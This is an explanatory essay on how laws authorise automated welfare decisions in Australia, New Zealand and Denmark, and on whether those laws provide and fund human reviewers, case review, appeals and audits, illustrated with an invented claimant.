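# Whether laws that automate welfare decisions also provide the people to check them

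## How a law hands welfare decisions to a computer

Automated welfare decision-making is the use of computer programs to grant, change, suspend or refuse social security payments with no substantial human involvement. The practice is much older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. Australia's parliament authorised computer decisions across its whole social security law in 2001. By November 2024, the country's Attorney-General's Department had counted 46 pieces of federal legislation with such provisions, in areas including migration, aged care and veterans' entitlements (*Use of automated decision-making by government*, 2024).

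The main argument for using programs is that they process large volumes quickly and treat identical cases identically. This consistency also spreads mistakes, because an official who misreads a rule gets some cases wrong, while a program with a badly written rule gets every matching case wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) therefore advises Australian agencies to plan, before switching a system on, how they would find and repair mass errors. Agencies need paid staff to notice these errors before they can be repaired.

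### Two kinds of program

Most of these programs are rules-based systems, which apply fixed, written rules to a person's data. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment that must go to any applicant over 18. The program reads the date of birth from the identity documents, works out the age and approves the payment. Calculating a weekly rate from a formula in an act works the same way. Such a system goes wrong when its code doesn't match the law, the data are wrong, or the rules don't account for a person's circumstances. A reviewer who has the act, the rule and the data can usually redo the steps and find the fault.

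A risk-scoring system uses past data to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. The statute contains nothing to check that estimate against. If the system learned its own patterns from the data, even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. Scores that are accurate on average can also be wrong about individual people. In *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), the legal scholar Terry Carney cites a study of a related Flemish tool that predicts long-term unemployment. The study found that jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classed as high-risk.

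Neither kind has to involve a chatbot. Work and Income, New Zealand's benefits agency, tells claimants in *Automated decision-making* that it uses no generative AI in these processes.

### One claimant, three decisions

Dana is an invented claimant in an invented country whose rules are based mostly on those of Australia and New Zealand. She is 34 and has just left a warehouse job.

Dana applies online. A program confirms her identity and residence, compares the wages she declared with tax records, applies the income test and works out a weekly rate. None of these steps requires judgement, so if the claim involved nothing else, the program could finish it in seconds. But Dana resigned, and the law makes people wait several weeks for money if they left work without good reason. Deciding whether her reason was good does require judgement, so the program passes the claim to an official. If the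 program also proposes an answer, the official's check of that answer before it takes effect is a case review.

The amount of checking at this point varies widely. The Attorney-General's Department describes arrangements ranging from a computer that fetches records and leaves all the analysis to an official, to an official who signs a recommended decision without significant analysis. In the second case a human formally makes the decision, but it is automated under the definition above. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) draws a similar line, counting software that effectively replaces a human decision and excluding software that only aids one.

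Some designers would let the program approve claims but require an official to refuse them. The department raises this as an option for particularly sensitive decisions, but notes the objection that where the law leaves no discretion, the official will reach the same answer and the claimant will be delayed for nothing. The objection holds for a 17-year-old who applies for a payment that starts at 18. It is less convincing if someone mistyped the date of birth, because an official might spot the error and a program reading the same field would not.

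A year later Dana has part-time work, and her yearly review is due. New Zealand's Work and Income already uses automated decisions to re-grant Jobseeker Support, the main unemployment payment, when a person meets all the criteria. A correct renewal needs no human check, but suppose Dana's employer reported four weeks of pay as if she had earned it in two. The program would then count double her actual income and cut her rate. A case review would let an official see the cut before it reaches her bank account. The official also needs an override, the power to replace the computer's result, or they would have to let through a figure they can see is wrong.

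The program sends Dana a message asking her to confirm her income. She misses it, and on the due date her payment is suspended. No official has looked at the case, and any further check happens only if she asks for one. She can request an internal review, in which the same agency looks at the decision again. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (2022) required that a review of a challenged automated decision not itself be automated. Without this rule, the same program could confirm its own decision. If the agency stands by the result, she can appeal to an outside tribunal or court.

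Dana may not get that far, because she may not even know that a computer stopped her payment. Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 federal agencies and found that only four disclosed automated decision-making in the information they must publish about their operations, according to GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved*. That finding concerns published information, and an agency could still tell each claimant by letter. Carney adds that the process itself imposes what researchers call administrative burden. People have to learn the rules, comply with them and put up with the stress, and this is hardest for those with the fewest resources. A lost payment also hurts the household budget at once, so Dana could miss the rent months before she wins her appeal.

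These checks cover only Dana's case. If the same payroll error affected 4,000 other people, a reviewer could correct her rate and never learn about them. Finding them takes an audit, which checks the whole system, usually by testing a sample of decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. Audits matter most when a program is consistently wrong, as in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that by Carney's account raised 794,000 unfounded debts. Auditors also need records. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants each system to generate an audit trail, a log of every step leading to a decision, because a printout of the outcome won't show which rule produced it.

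### Why the computer needs a law

Welfare statutes usually give the power to grant a payment to an office-holder, such as the Secretary or a minister, and staff act under that person's authority. A computer program is not a member of staff, so if it produces a refusal on its own, a court may have to decide whether anyone with the power to refuse the payment has done so.

In Australia, a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority, according to *Automated decision making* (March 2026), guidance from the office that drafts federal bills, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel. An agency must consult the Attorney-General's Department before it asks for a provision granting this authority. The Commonwealth Ombudsman distinguishes the authority to make a decision from the authority to automate it. Parliament grants the second through an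 authorising provision, which lets a computer make a decision the law would otherwise give to an official.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and he asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43, interest included. Pintarich borrowed money because of the letter and paid on time. In 2016 the office cancelled only part of the interest, and he went to court, arguing that the letter had already settled the matter. Two of the three judges agreed with his reading of the letter but ruled against him. They held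 that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion as well as an outward act, and that nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest.

The ruling is fairly narrow. An officer was handling the file, no program was deciding anything by itself, and the majority thought the situation was unlikely to arise often. They also accepted that their account of a decision might not fit every legal issue. But if a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion, a program working alone can't make one. Justice Kerr, dissenting, pointed out that several departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He also worried that agencies could disown letters that everyone else had relied on.

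An authorising provision removes the doubt by treating the program's output as a person's act. The law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021) reproduces the Australian social security provision, section 6A. It lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to be used for any decision the Secretary may make under the social security law, and the program's decision is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". This helps Dana as well as the agency, because the department can't say that nobody decided, and she has a decision to challenge.

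The clause does not provide anyone to check the decisions for the Secretary, who is legally answerable for a very large number of them and will see almost none. Britain's equivalent, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, allows decisions "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The barristers' magazine Counsel takes this to presume human responsibility for the computers. That is a fair reading, but an officer can be responsible for running a machine without examining any of its results. Neither clause by itself obliges anyone to examine them. Rights to review and appeal have to come from elsewhere in the law.

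Much automation needs no authorising provision. Australian courts generally use "decision" to mean only the final, operative step, so a program that just gives an official information or a recommendation does not make one. An agency could therefore run a risk-scoring system without express legal permission, as long as an official signs off at the end. The Attorney-General's Department concedes that some automated steps influence the outcome so strongly that they may warrant the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

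The Office of Parliamentary Counsel separates objective criteria, such as age, from matters that require judgement, such as whether a person "has made reasonable efforts". If a program for unemployment benefit reduces that test to, say, ten job applications a month, it replaces the legal question with an easier one. Australian Senate committees check bills for this problem, and agencies should take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a clause that lets a computer make such decisions.

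The published guidance on what else a provision should contain has become less detailed. In its November 2025 version, also called *Automated decision making* (2025), the drafting office expected a provision to list the decisions the computer may make, provide for telling each affected person that a computer made theirs, and let an official substitute a different decision when the computer's is wrong. The March 2026 version keeps only a general expectation of "transparency requirements and safeguards" and refers agencies to the Attorney-General's Department for the particulars. The expectations may be unchanged, since the government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a general framework for automated decisions, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, but outsiders can no longer read them in the note. Neither version mentions the staff who would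 substitute decisions or the money to employ them.

### Where the money is

Most laws do not include funding. A welfare act creates powers, duties and entitlements, while parliaments generally pay for an agency's staff through separate budget laws, often a year at a time. A bill can include its own funding, but the typical statute does not mention reviewers' salaries, whether or not the government plans to hire them.

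A statute alone doesn't show how well an agency can check automated welfare decisions. The act may fund no reviewers while the agency already employs hundreds out of its ordinary budget. An act can also give every claimant the right to a human review in a year when the budget cuts the staff who would do it. Checking depends on oversight capacity, meaning the staff, time, skills, information and money available for case review, internal review, appeals and audit. A budget would show reviewers' salaries, but not how well they can find errors. Carney describes Australian officials with too little time to detect less obvious errors, and internal reviewers who often concentrate on very basic ones, such as whether the agency has correctly recorded someone as part of a couple.

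The evidence is spread across different documents. When a government introduces a bill, it often publishes an impact statement, which estimates the bill's costs, savings and effects. For one New Zealand bill, the disclosure statement on the Parliamentary Counsel Office's website says that automated decisions will help to administer mandatory benefit reviews, and refers readers to a separate impact statement from the ministry. Funding can also come without a welfare bill. Australia's 2021–22 budget put $200 million into improving the government's online portal, including chatbots, according to Carney.

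An impact statement should include a simple estimate of the staff time needed to check automated decisions. Suppose an agency automates a million yearly reviews and one in ten lowers or stops a payment. If an official spends 20 minutes on each of those 100,000 results before it takes effect, checking them takes about 33,000 hours a year, or roughly 22 full-time staff at 1,500 hours each. These figures are invented, but a ministry that has planned for case review will have its own. An impact statement that includes the salaries saved by automation but omits the cost of checking is much stronger evidence of missing oversight than a statute that doesn't mention checking. It still isn't conclusive, because the agency may reassign existing staff.

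### Six questions for comparing laws

Dana's three decisions, the legal authority behind them and the budget for checking them give six questions to put to any country's law.

1. Which decisions may be automated? Some provisions name particular decisions, and others, like section 6A, cover everything under an act. It matters whether refusals, suspensions and judgement calls fall inside.
2. Can a person change the result before it takes effect? A yes means that an official sees Dana's suspension, with the power to stop it, while she is still receiving money.
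3. Can the reviewer substitute a new decision? A reviewer who can only send the case back to the same program may get the same answer again. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's 2025 note also asked drafters to consider whether the official has a duty to think about substitution when a claimant requests it, since an official can simply leave an optional power unused.
4. Is there an appeal outside the agency? The details count here too, such as whether the claimant must go through internal review first and whether payments continue in the meantime.
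5. Does anyone independent audit the system? An agency's own quality checks are useful, but the people who run them answer to the managers who chose the system.
6. Are staff or money named? The statute, the impact statement or the budget can each supply a yes. A no requires a search of all three.

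## The case for writing human checks and their funding into the law

Some lawyers and legislators argue that a law which lets a computer decide welfare claims should also guarantee that there are people to check its decisions. They consider the law incomplete if it leaves the funding for these reviewers to next year's budget.

Much of the argument goes back to *Technological Due Process* (2008), which the American law professor Danielle Citron wrote after several US states had automated their benefits systems. Due process is the constitutional rule that government must warn people before it takes something important from them, and must hear their side. Citron describes two checks that American law had placed on agencies. A person whose case an agency decided got a notice and a hearing, and the public could usually comment on a general rule before the agency made it. An automated system bypasses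 both checks. The programmer who turns a rule into code often changes it without meaning to, nobody gets to comment on the changed rule, and the program then applies it to people who can't see it.

### The premises

The argument starts from the fact that computers repeat errors. Colorado switched on a new benefits system in September 2004, and by the time Citron wrote, it had issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations on Medicaid (public health cover for poorer people), food stamps and welfare. She attributes many of them to programmers who had mistranslated hundreds of rules. About 2.9% of Colorado's food stamp decisions were wrong before the launch, and 7.4% were wrong in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. Citron suspected that a less severe failure might never have been discovered.

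The people affected also have trouble challenging wrong decisions. Colorado's system kept no audit trail, so a claimant with a wrong result couldn't readily tell whether the program had used the wrong facts or the wrong rule. Hearing officers tended to assume that the computer was right. An expert witness could have shown otherwise, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure the state owes a person by weighing its benefit against its cost. Citron expected that providing an expert would almost always fail that test.

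Suppose it costs $100,000 to work out why the program misread Dana's pay, and the error has cost her $1,500. No tribunal would order the work for her sake alone. But if 4,000 other people have each lost the same amount to the same error, their losses total $6 million, and one investigation would serve them all. A test applied to one claimant at a time leaves out that total. Citron proposed replacing part of the adversarial hearing with an "inquisitorial model of quality control", in which someone looks for faults instead of waiting for a claimant to prove one.

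Australian officials have accepted much of this. The Attorney-General's Department wrote in its 2024 consultation paper that Robodebt had shown how much harm can occur before reviews and court cases stop it. It added that safeguards at every stage could divide the work of finding errors more fairly between the agency and the claimant.

The next premise is that agencies under pressure to save money will cut any check that no law protects. Automation's supporters often promote it as a way to save on staff. Citron reports that Texas expected its new system to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years, and that Florida reduced the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43% after automating benefits. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Colorado, because the Texas figure is a projection and neither figure counts reviewers separately. Still, people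 who have processed claims by hand are the most likely to recognise a wrong result, and the Attorney-General's Department lists the de-skilling of officials among the risks of automation. An agency that cuts its checks may therefore have no staff who know how to do them if it later wants to restore them.

Guidance and internal policy offer weaker protection than a statute, as Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, argues in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions is voluntary, and she found it unclear whether any agency complies with it. The federal policy on AI in government is mandatory, but it doesn't cover programs that use no AI, which make up most of the systems in question. A policy can also change with the minister. A 2026 disability bill required the government to issue guidance on automation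 but didn't specify its content. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) objected that "the Minister or CEO of the day" should not decide when and how to automate without strong legal limits.

If all of this is right, a law that automates welfare decisions should also require human checks and provide the means to carry them out. Supporters of this view have worked out the duty to check in much more detail than the means.

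### What the Robodebt inquiry asked for

The argument went furthest in Australia, after a debt scheme wrongly averaged people's incomes. In July 2023 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, made two recommendations about automation.

In recommendation 17.1, the commission said the government "should consider" legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automated government services. Where agencies automate decisions, the commission wanted people to have a clear path to review, departmental websites to explain the process in plain language, and independent experts to be able to examine the algorithms and business rules (the written logic a program follows). In recommendation 17.2, it said the government "should consider" creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine the technical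 side as well as fairness, bias and ease of use.

The recommendations on a legal framework and a monitoring body ask the government only to consider acting, and neither mentions staff or money. The Australian Government (2026), replying in March to a Senate inquiry into AI, wrote that it had accepted both, but this did not commit it to a law or an auditor. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney told parliament that the government had accepted recommendations "to introduce" the framework and "to establish" the body. That overstates what the government had agreed to, though the criticism is understandable after three years of considering the reform.

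The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Its paper set out options for each stage of automated decision-making, including risk assessments before launch, regular internal and external audits, a power for officials to replace a wrong decision with a correct one, and rights to review. It also suggested requiring officials to consider using that power whenever they find an error. The department's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), records 41 public submissions, eight roundtables and a survey with only 20 respondents. Of those, 18 thought it very important to be able to ask for a review, and 17 that a human can fix an error.

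None of the paper's nine questions asked who would do the checking or what it would cost. The themes in the summary also leave out resources, although respondents wanted human intervention at several stages. The omission matters because the department raised cost as an objection to sending clear-cut refusals to an official.

In 2026 the government listed the Attorney-General's framework among five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews. The department had been working on it since at least November 2024, so this was less of a change than it sounds. A related duty does have a start date. From 10 December 2026 the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use. Dana could then learn from the policy that computers make decisions like hers, but she would have no new right to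 a notice about her own case or to have a person look at it.

### The Chaney bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September 2026 as a private member's bill, meaning it does not come from the government. OPAX, a site that tracks the Australian parliament, has a machine-written summary of the provisions on its page *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney's policy paper, which inspired the bill, explains the reasoning behind the provisions and gives more detail, though the bill may differ from it.

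The bill would not give any agency a new power to automate. Existing authorising provisions such as section 6A would stay in force, but the bill would add conditions for using them to make significant decisions. It would stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. An official would probably still decide whether Dana had a good reason to resign, unless an exception applied. Agencies would also have to assess the risks before automating.

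An agency would have to tell people when an automated decision affects them and give a meaningful explanation. Chaney asks for reasons in plain English, with a technical account on request, and suggests that an AI tool that can't explain its decisions may be unlawful. These proposals address Citron's complaint about notices more directly than the Privacy Act does.

The human check applies only to high-risk uses. As a decision that could be high-risk, Chaney's paper gives the example of Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, cancelling a payment, so the suspension of Dana's payment might well qualify. The paper proposes that a human "should be required to check" such decisions and be free to change them. The OPAX summary describes a weaker requirement, for "human override capability". Chaney's statement on introducing the bill (2026) promises "mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk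 decisions", which is closer to the paper. With only an override capability, an official could reverse Dana's suspension but may never open her file, whereas a required check means an official sees the suspension before the money stops.

There is a similar gap between Chaney's promise of "a fast, genuine right to review" and the OPAX summary, which refers to preserving existing avenues of review. In her paper, she calls for a quick internal review and an outside tribunal that can remake a high-risk decision by hand. She was reacting to the disability scheme, where by her account a tribunal can only send a case back for the same tool to recalculate.

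The bill would create a public register of automated systems and make the Commonwealth Ombudsman responsible for reviewing and auditing them. These audit provisions come closest to recommendation 17.2, and they are the only part of the bill that would reliably find Dana's 4,000 fellow claimants.

No funding appears in Chaney's statement or in the OPAX summary. Her paper does recognise the need. It describes the Ombudsman's current resources as limited, and it calls for an independent overseer with "adequate resourcing and powers". It also admits that a flood of reviews could burden the government, and suggests that some low-risk decisions may not need review rights. That is a sensible economy, and it departs from what her constituents told her. Nearly 85% of the 761 people who answered her survey wanted human oversight of every automated decision. (They all came from one electorate, so they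 are not a sample of Australian opinion.)

The government is unlikely to support the bill, according to the summary of a news report on Chaney's website, *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said consultations were continuing so that the government's own framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". OPAX records no stage for Chaney's bill after 7 September, and the government appears not to have released a draft of its framework by early December. Private members' bills seldom get far, and four of the five other Chaney bills on the site are no longer on the list of business before the House.

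### A duty without money

Someone could accept every premise above and still think the bill repeats the fault its supporters see in other laws. They object to laws that automate decisions but leave the checking to a budget that may never arrive. The bill would require risk assessments, notices, explanations, overrides and audits, but it leaves the funding for them to the same budget.

If the law requires human checks but doesn't fund them, the checks are likely to be superficial. The invented agency in the previous section needed 22 full-time staff to spend 20 minutes on each of 100,000 adverse results. If it can spare only five, each result gets four and a half minutes. Officials would then approve most of what they see, and the agency could truthfully tell a court or a journalist that a human had checked every case. That might leave claimants worse off than a system that openly had no checks,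 because a tribunal might give a checked decision more weight.

Chaney's plan lacks funding partly because of section 56 of the Australian Constitution, which bars parliament from passing a bill that appropriates public money unless the Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, has recommended the spending. A member outside the government can write the duty into a bill but can't fund it. The lack of funding is therefore weak evidence of what Chaney wants, but her plan needs the cooperation of a government that prefers its own plan.

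Supporters can also point out that a legal duty to provide reviewers would stop an agency from lawfully cutting them when money runs short. Claimants, courts and the Ombudsman could hold the agency to that duty, whereas without it the agency could make the cut without anyone outside knowing. The strength of this protection depends on the penalty. If a decision made without the required check were invalid, the agency would face repaying thousands of people and would have a strong reason to hire reviewers. If the only consequence were a critical report from an Ombudsman who is also short of staff, a finance department could tolerate it.

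A government has funded such a duty at least once. An earlier government bill responding to Robodebt strengthened the Ombudsman's access to agencies' records and computer systems, including remote access, as iTnews reported in *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. The trade site Public Spectrum put the funding at A$2.3 million over four years and A$700,000 a year after that. That is only about A$575,000 a year over the first four years, enough for perhaps four investigators at an assumed A$130,000 each, and it paid for investigations into systemic problems rather than checks on individual decisions before they take effect.

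Chaney argues that automating routine work leaves public servants more time for complex cases, which suggests that an agency could use the savings to help pay for its reviewers. But Texas planned to take its savings by cutting jobs, and a law that only requires checks would not stop another agency from doing the same.

A legislature could deal with this by letting an agency use a computer to refuse, cut or suspend payments only while it publishes how many reviewers it employs and how long they spend on each case, and only while both figures stay above a minimum. An agency that dismissed its reviewers would then lose the power to automate these decisions. Because the clause would not appropriate money, it might avoid the constitutional obstacle. Limiting the condition to adverse decisions would let automated approvals continue during a shortage of reviewers, so claimants would not have to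 wait for payments that a program could approve in seconds.

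## The case for broad powers governed by departmental standards

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has argued in detail for the opposite approach. It wanted a broad legal power to automate welfare decisions, with the details of the safeguards in a standard that it writes and can revise itself. Parliament widened the ministry's power in May 2026. In June, when a committee questioned officials about the change, the officials called using automated tools for some benefit decisions a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026).

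### Large numbers of simple decisions

The case for broad powers begins with the number of decisions the ministry makes. Louise Upston, the minister responsible, says it makes millions a year, many of them straightforward (New Zealand Government, 2026). A good example is the Winter Energy Payment, which helps people on a state pension or a qualifying benefit with heating costs for 22 weeks from 1 May. The ministry already knows who they are, so a program can pay them without an application or any judgement.

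In an impact statement completed in February 2025, the Ministry of Social Development (2025) estimated that granting this payment by hand would take about 600 full-time staff a day for eight weeks. It assumed a little over 900,000 recipients, the number in June 2022. Over 40 working days, each official would grant about 38 payments a day, at 12 minutes apiece, which is plausible. Because the work would last only eight weeks a year, it is equivalent to about 120 people working all year, at 1,500 hours each.

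The estimate shows the staff time needed without any automation, which few people who want human checks propose. Checking one grant in every hundred, at the same 12 minutes each, would take about 1,800 hours, slightly more than one person's working year. This sample would still miss anyone the program had wrongly left out, such as the thousands of pensioners who did not get the payment this year, according to the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026). Finding them would require sampling people who received nothing.

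The ministry's other staffing figure concerns child support. Until July 2023, the state generally kept the child support paid for sole parents on benefits to offset the cost of those benefits. The money now goes to the parent, and the ministry counts it as income, which can lower the benefit. The ministry estimated that automating this income check let it avoid hiring about 150 full-time staff to handle roughly 50,800 families a year. That is a little over four hours a year per family, or about 22 minutes a month, for payments that can change every month.

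This example is the better one for the government because the reform gave poor families more money. The Ministry of Social Development and Inland Revenue's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2022) estimated that about 41,550 sole-parent families would gain an average of $47 a week. A government might hesitate to pass on small, irregular payments if an official had to handle each one. But the 150 are hires the ministry avoided rather than jobs it cut, and the automated version still needed extra permanent staff. The two agencies expected the automated version to cost about $9.2 million a year to run. Like the estimate of 600, this figure doesn't show how many people it would take to check the program's results.

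### Officials make mistakes too

Human decisions set a low standard of accuracy. In 2024/25 New Zealand's officials got 78.8% of working-age benefit assessments right, against a target of at least 95%, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Our Key Performance Indicators*. The ministry based this figure on a representative sample of completed applications. A program that applied the rules correctly every time would avoid some of the officials' errors.

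How many mistakes it would avoid depends on where the mistakes occur. The Ministry of Social Development's *New Zealanders get the support they require* reports accuracy of 86.1% for main benefits and 94.4% for assessments related to the state pension. Officials' mistakes are concentrated in top-up payments, such as Temporary Additional Support for people in hardship, where the rules are complicated. The ministry now relies more on people to process that payment. To reduce mistakes, some offices began checking every application for it by hand before processing. A budget initiative described in the ministry's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes* also takes automation out of online reapplications for it, and out of food and dental grants.

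Officials can also repeat one mistake thousands of times, which weakens the claim that computers are uniquely prone to this danger. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises the work of Britain's parliament, reports that over ten years, flawed guidance on averaging earnings led the benefits department to wrongly record about 26,000 carers as overpaid. The department must now review 200,000 cases. A wrong instruction does similar damage whether a programmer or a manager writes it, so an audit should cover the guidance that staff follow as well as the code.

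Supporters also say automation pays people sooner. New claimants on working-age benefits wait an average of 14.4 working days between first contacting the ministry and receiving money. Part of that wait is time claimants spend finding documents, which a faster program won't shorten unless it can get the information elsewhere. The ministry plans to use tax records on wages by default from July 2028, which could spare claimants some of that work.

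The last practical argument, which Chaney also makes, is that automation frees staff for harder cases. The ministry wants them to spend the time on conversations about finding work, to help meet a government target of 50,000 fewer people on Jobseeker Support by 2030. That is a reasonable use of staff time, but it commits none of the freed time to checking what the programs do.

### Why keep the detail out of the statute

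In its February 2025 statement, the Ministry of Social Development considered four ways to strengthen its safeguards and rejected them all. One was to list every automated process in law. Officials would then need a legal amendment whenever they added or changed a process, and the ministry already had to publish a list. Two others would have put either the main principles of its Automated Decision-Making Standard or the whole document into legislation, which the ministry thought would make the Standard slow to adapt as technology changed. The fourth was an outside review of whether its systems complied. The ministry objected that skilled reviewers were scarce and expensive, and said a single watchdog for all agencies would be better.

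New Zealand had no such watchdog. A 2024 report to the minister, released with the Ministry of Social Development's *Official Information Act request* (2025), gives this as the reason the ministry had to monitor itself. The Privacy Commissioner's office, the Department of Internal Affairs and the Public Service Commission preferred a more prescriptive act. The Commissioner's office also suggested a statutory way to hold the ministry to its Standard, though it agreed that outside review might fit better in a government-wide framework.

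The claim that technology changes too fast for legislation is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description of its own programs as making simple, rules-based decisions. A duty to tell people that a computer decided their case, or to have a person hear their challenge, would suit a program from 2001 as well as one from 2026. Technical testing methods do change, so they belong in a standard.

The ministry's own record is a better argument for departmental standards. Its earlier Standard required only that the review of a challenged decision not be automated. Since a revision in 2026, the Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard* has also required that reviewers be able to correct the decision and look beyond the automated step. That last change could greatly help a claimant whose payment stopped because she missed a letter, since a reviewer confined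 to the automated step could only confirm that no reply had arrived. The ministry made the improvement without waiting for a bill and could undo it the same way, although the 2023 child support law requires it to consult the Privacy Commissioner before changing the Standard, and to publish the result.

### What the Standard requires

The Standard applies when the ministry proposes to automate a decision that could affect someone's entitlement, eligibility, obligations or sanctions. The chief executive can approve exceptions.

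Before launch, staff must assess whether the program will produce the expected results and, as far as possible, avoid denying people what they are owed. The Standard sets no minimum accuracy rate, although the ministry requires 95% accuracy from its human assessors. The ministry could set a minimum for each program without changing any law.

The Standard defines bias as a tendency to create unfair and unjustified outcomes for a group. Staff must test for it beforehand and try to remove or reduce it. If they can't reduce it enough, the process must include substantial human involvement, and the decision then no longer counts as automated.

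Suppose a test showed that a program would stop payments to blind people twice as often as to others, because screen-reading software couldn't open its letters. The ministry could fix the letters. If a smaller gap remained, the Business Owner, the manager accountable for the process, could accept the remaining risk. If the ministry couldn't reduce the gap sufficiently, an official would have to take a substantial part in the decisions. This requirement limits automation more than anything in Australia's section 6A does. But the Standard doesn't define "sufficiently" or "substantial", and the person who accepts the risk is also responsible for the program.

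The ministry must publish which decisions it automates, how each process works and what part people play in it. It must also tell each affected person the outcome, who is accountable, how automation was involved and how to challenge the decision, including any deadlines. It can withhold some of the explanation, for instance to prevent fraud, but must then outline what it has withheld.

The Standard requires a clear way for people to take a challenge to a human reviewer, separate from the contact point for general enquiries. Claimants also keep the rights of review and appeal they would have if an official had made the decision. As in Dana's case, these checks happen only after the decision, and only if someone asks for them. The Standard never requires an official to look at a suspension before it takes effect, unless bias forces a change.

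Staff must monitor each program regularly, and since 2026 the ministry has had to agree how it will resource this work before switching the program on. Chaney's bill makes no such promise about staff, but this one sets no number and the ministry can't enforce it if its budget shrinks. When monitoring finds a problem, the ministry must correct it as soon as practicable or bring in substantial human involvement. Until then, the Business Owner accepts the risk, but claimants lose the money.

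Complaints would be an easy source of warnings, but in October 2025 the Ministry of Social Development said it couldn't count complaints about automated decisions because it doesn't sort complaints by topic. It asked the teams involved and found none, but conceded that others might be in the main system. An error that affected hundreds of people could therefore lead to hundreds of complaints that seem unrelated. At the time, the ministry's website listed two automated processes, although the February impact statement had described several more. The Standard's tests apply when someone proposes to automate a decision, so programs that were already running may never have gone through them.

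### Denmark's digital-ready laws

Keeping safeguards in a standard works best if the decisions themselves need no judgement. Denmark has tried to achieve this by changing how it writes laws. In January 2018 all the parties in its parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", and since July of that year ministries have had to assess how easily each bill could be administered digitally. Seven principles guide them. Among other things, rules should be simple and clear, allow full or partial automation, and use the same definitions as other laws so that agencies can share data.

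Denmark had practical reasons for writing laws precisely enough for a computer to apply. Older laws had accumulated exceptions and conflicting definitions of ordinary terms such as income, which made computer systems expensive to build and liable to fail. Clear rules are also easier for citizens to understand, and officials apply them more evenly. Denmark's approach answers one of Citron's complaints, because when parliament writes a precise rule, a programmer has less room to alter it by accident and the public can read and debate the version that will apply.

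Critics reply that the requirement pushes discretion out of the law. The organisation researchers Lise Justesen and Ursula Plesner examined this shift in a 2018 article whose Danish title means "From discretion to algorithm". If a law gave a travel supplement to people with "considerable" difficulty getting to work, an official would have to judge each case. If parliament replaced that test with a minimum distance of 30 kilometres, a program could decide every claim, but a disabled worker living ten kilometres away with no bus would get nothing. An appeal wouldn't help, because the tribunal would have to apply the same rule. Appeal rights protect people when officials or programs misapply a rule, but do much less for people whose circumstances the rule doesn't fit. Danish policy leaves room for judgement where a law needs it, so the result depends on how hard ministries resist replacing it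 with simpler rules.

### What it means when nobody answers

New Zealand has made the same kind of change to benefit reviews. The Ministry of Social Development had been using discretionary powers to start reviews automatically, ask for information and stop payments when people didn't reply. Its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (January 2025) proposed turning this into a fixed yearly duty for several benefits, so that the law would clearly allow a computer to carry it out. Claimants would get at least 20 working days' notice.

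If a claimant confirms that the ministry's information is correct, the program renews the payment. If she says that something is wrong, an official handles the review. If she doesn't provide the information, the program stops the payment on the review date without anyone looking at her case.

A computer will almost always determine correctly whether a welfare recipient has replied to a review by the due date. But the review exists to find out whether she is still entitled to the benefit, and a missing reply is weak evidence about that. She may have found a job and stopped caring about the benefit, or she may have moved house, be ill, or have trouble reading official letters.

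The proposal excused people who had been in hospital for more than 13 weeks, were in residential care or were caught in a declared emergency, and it let officials extend the deadline by up to 20 working days. But someone in hospital for six weeks could miss both the notice and the deadline without qualifying for the automatic exception. An official could exempt her individually, but only after she had contacted the ministry. The rule also needs judgement from the start, because someone has to decide whether a person's reason for not replying is good enough.

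The proposal covered about 332,000 people, including around 125,000 pensioners on top-up payments, most of whom had never had those payments reviewed. The ministry acknowledged that the change might confuse these pensioners and that its effect on them was hard to predict. British figures are a reason for caution about treating silence as a sign of ineligibility. Only 21% of reviews of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, find a payment error, according to Administrative Fairness Lab research cited in International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. People who ignore a letter are probably more likely than average to have lost their entitlement, but if most of those reviewed are being paid correctly, many of those who don't reply will be too.

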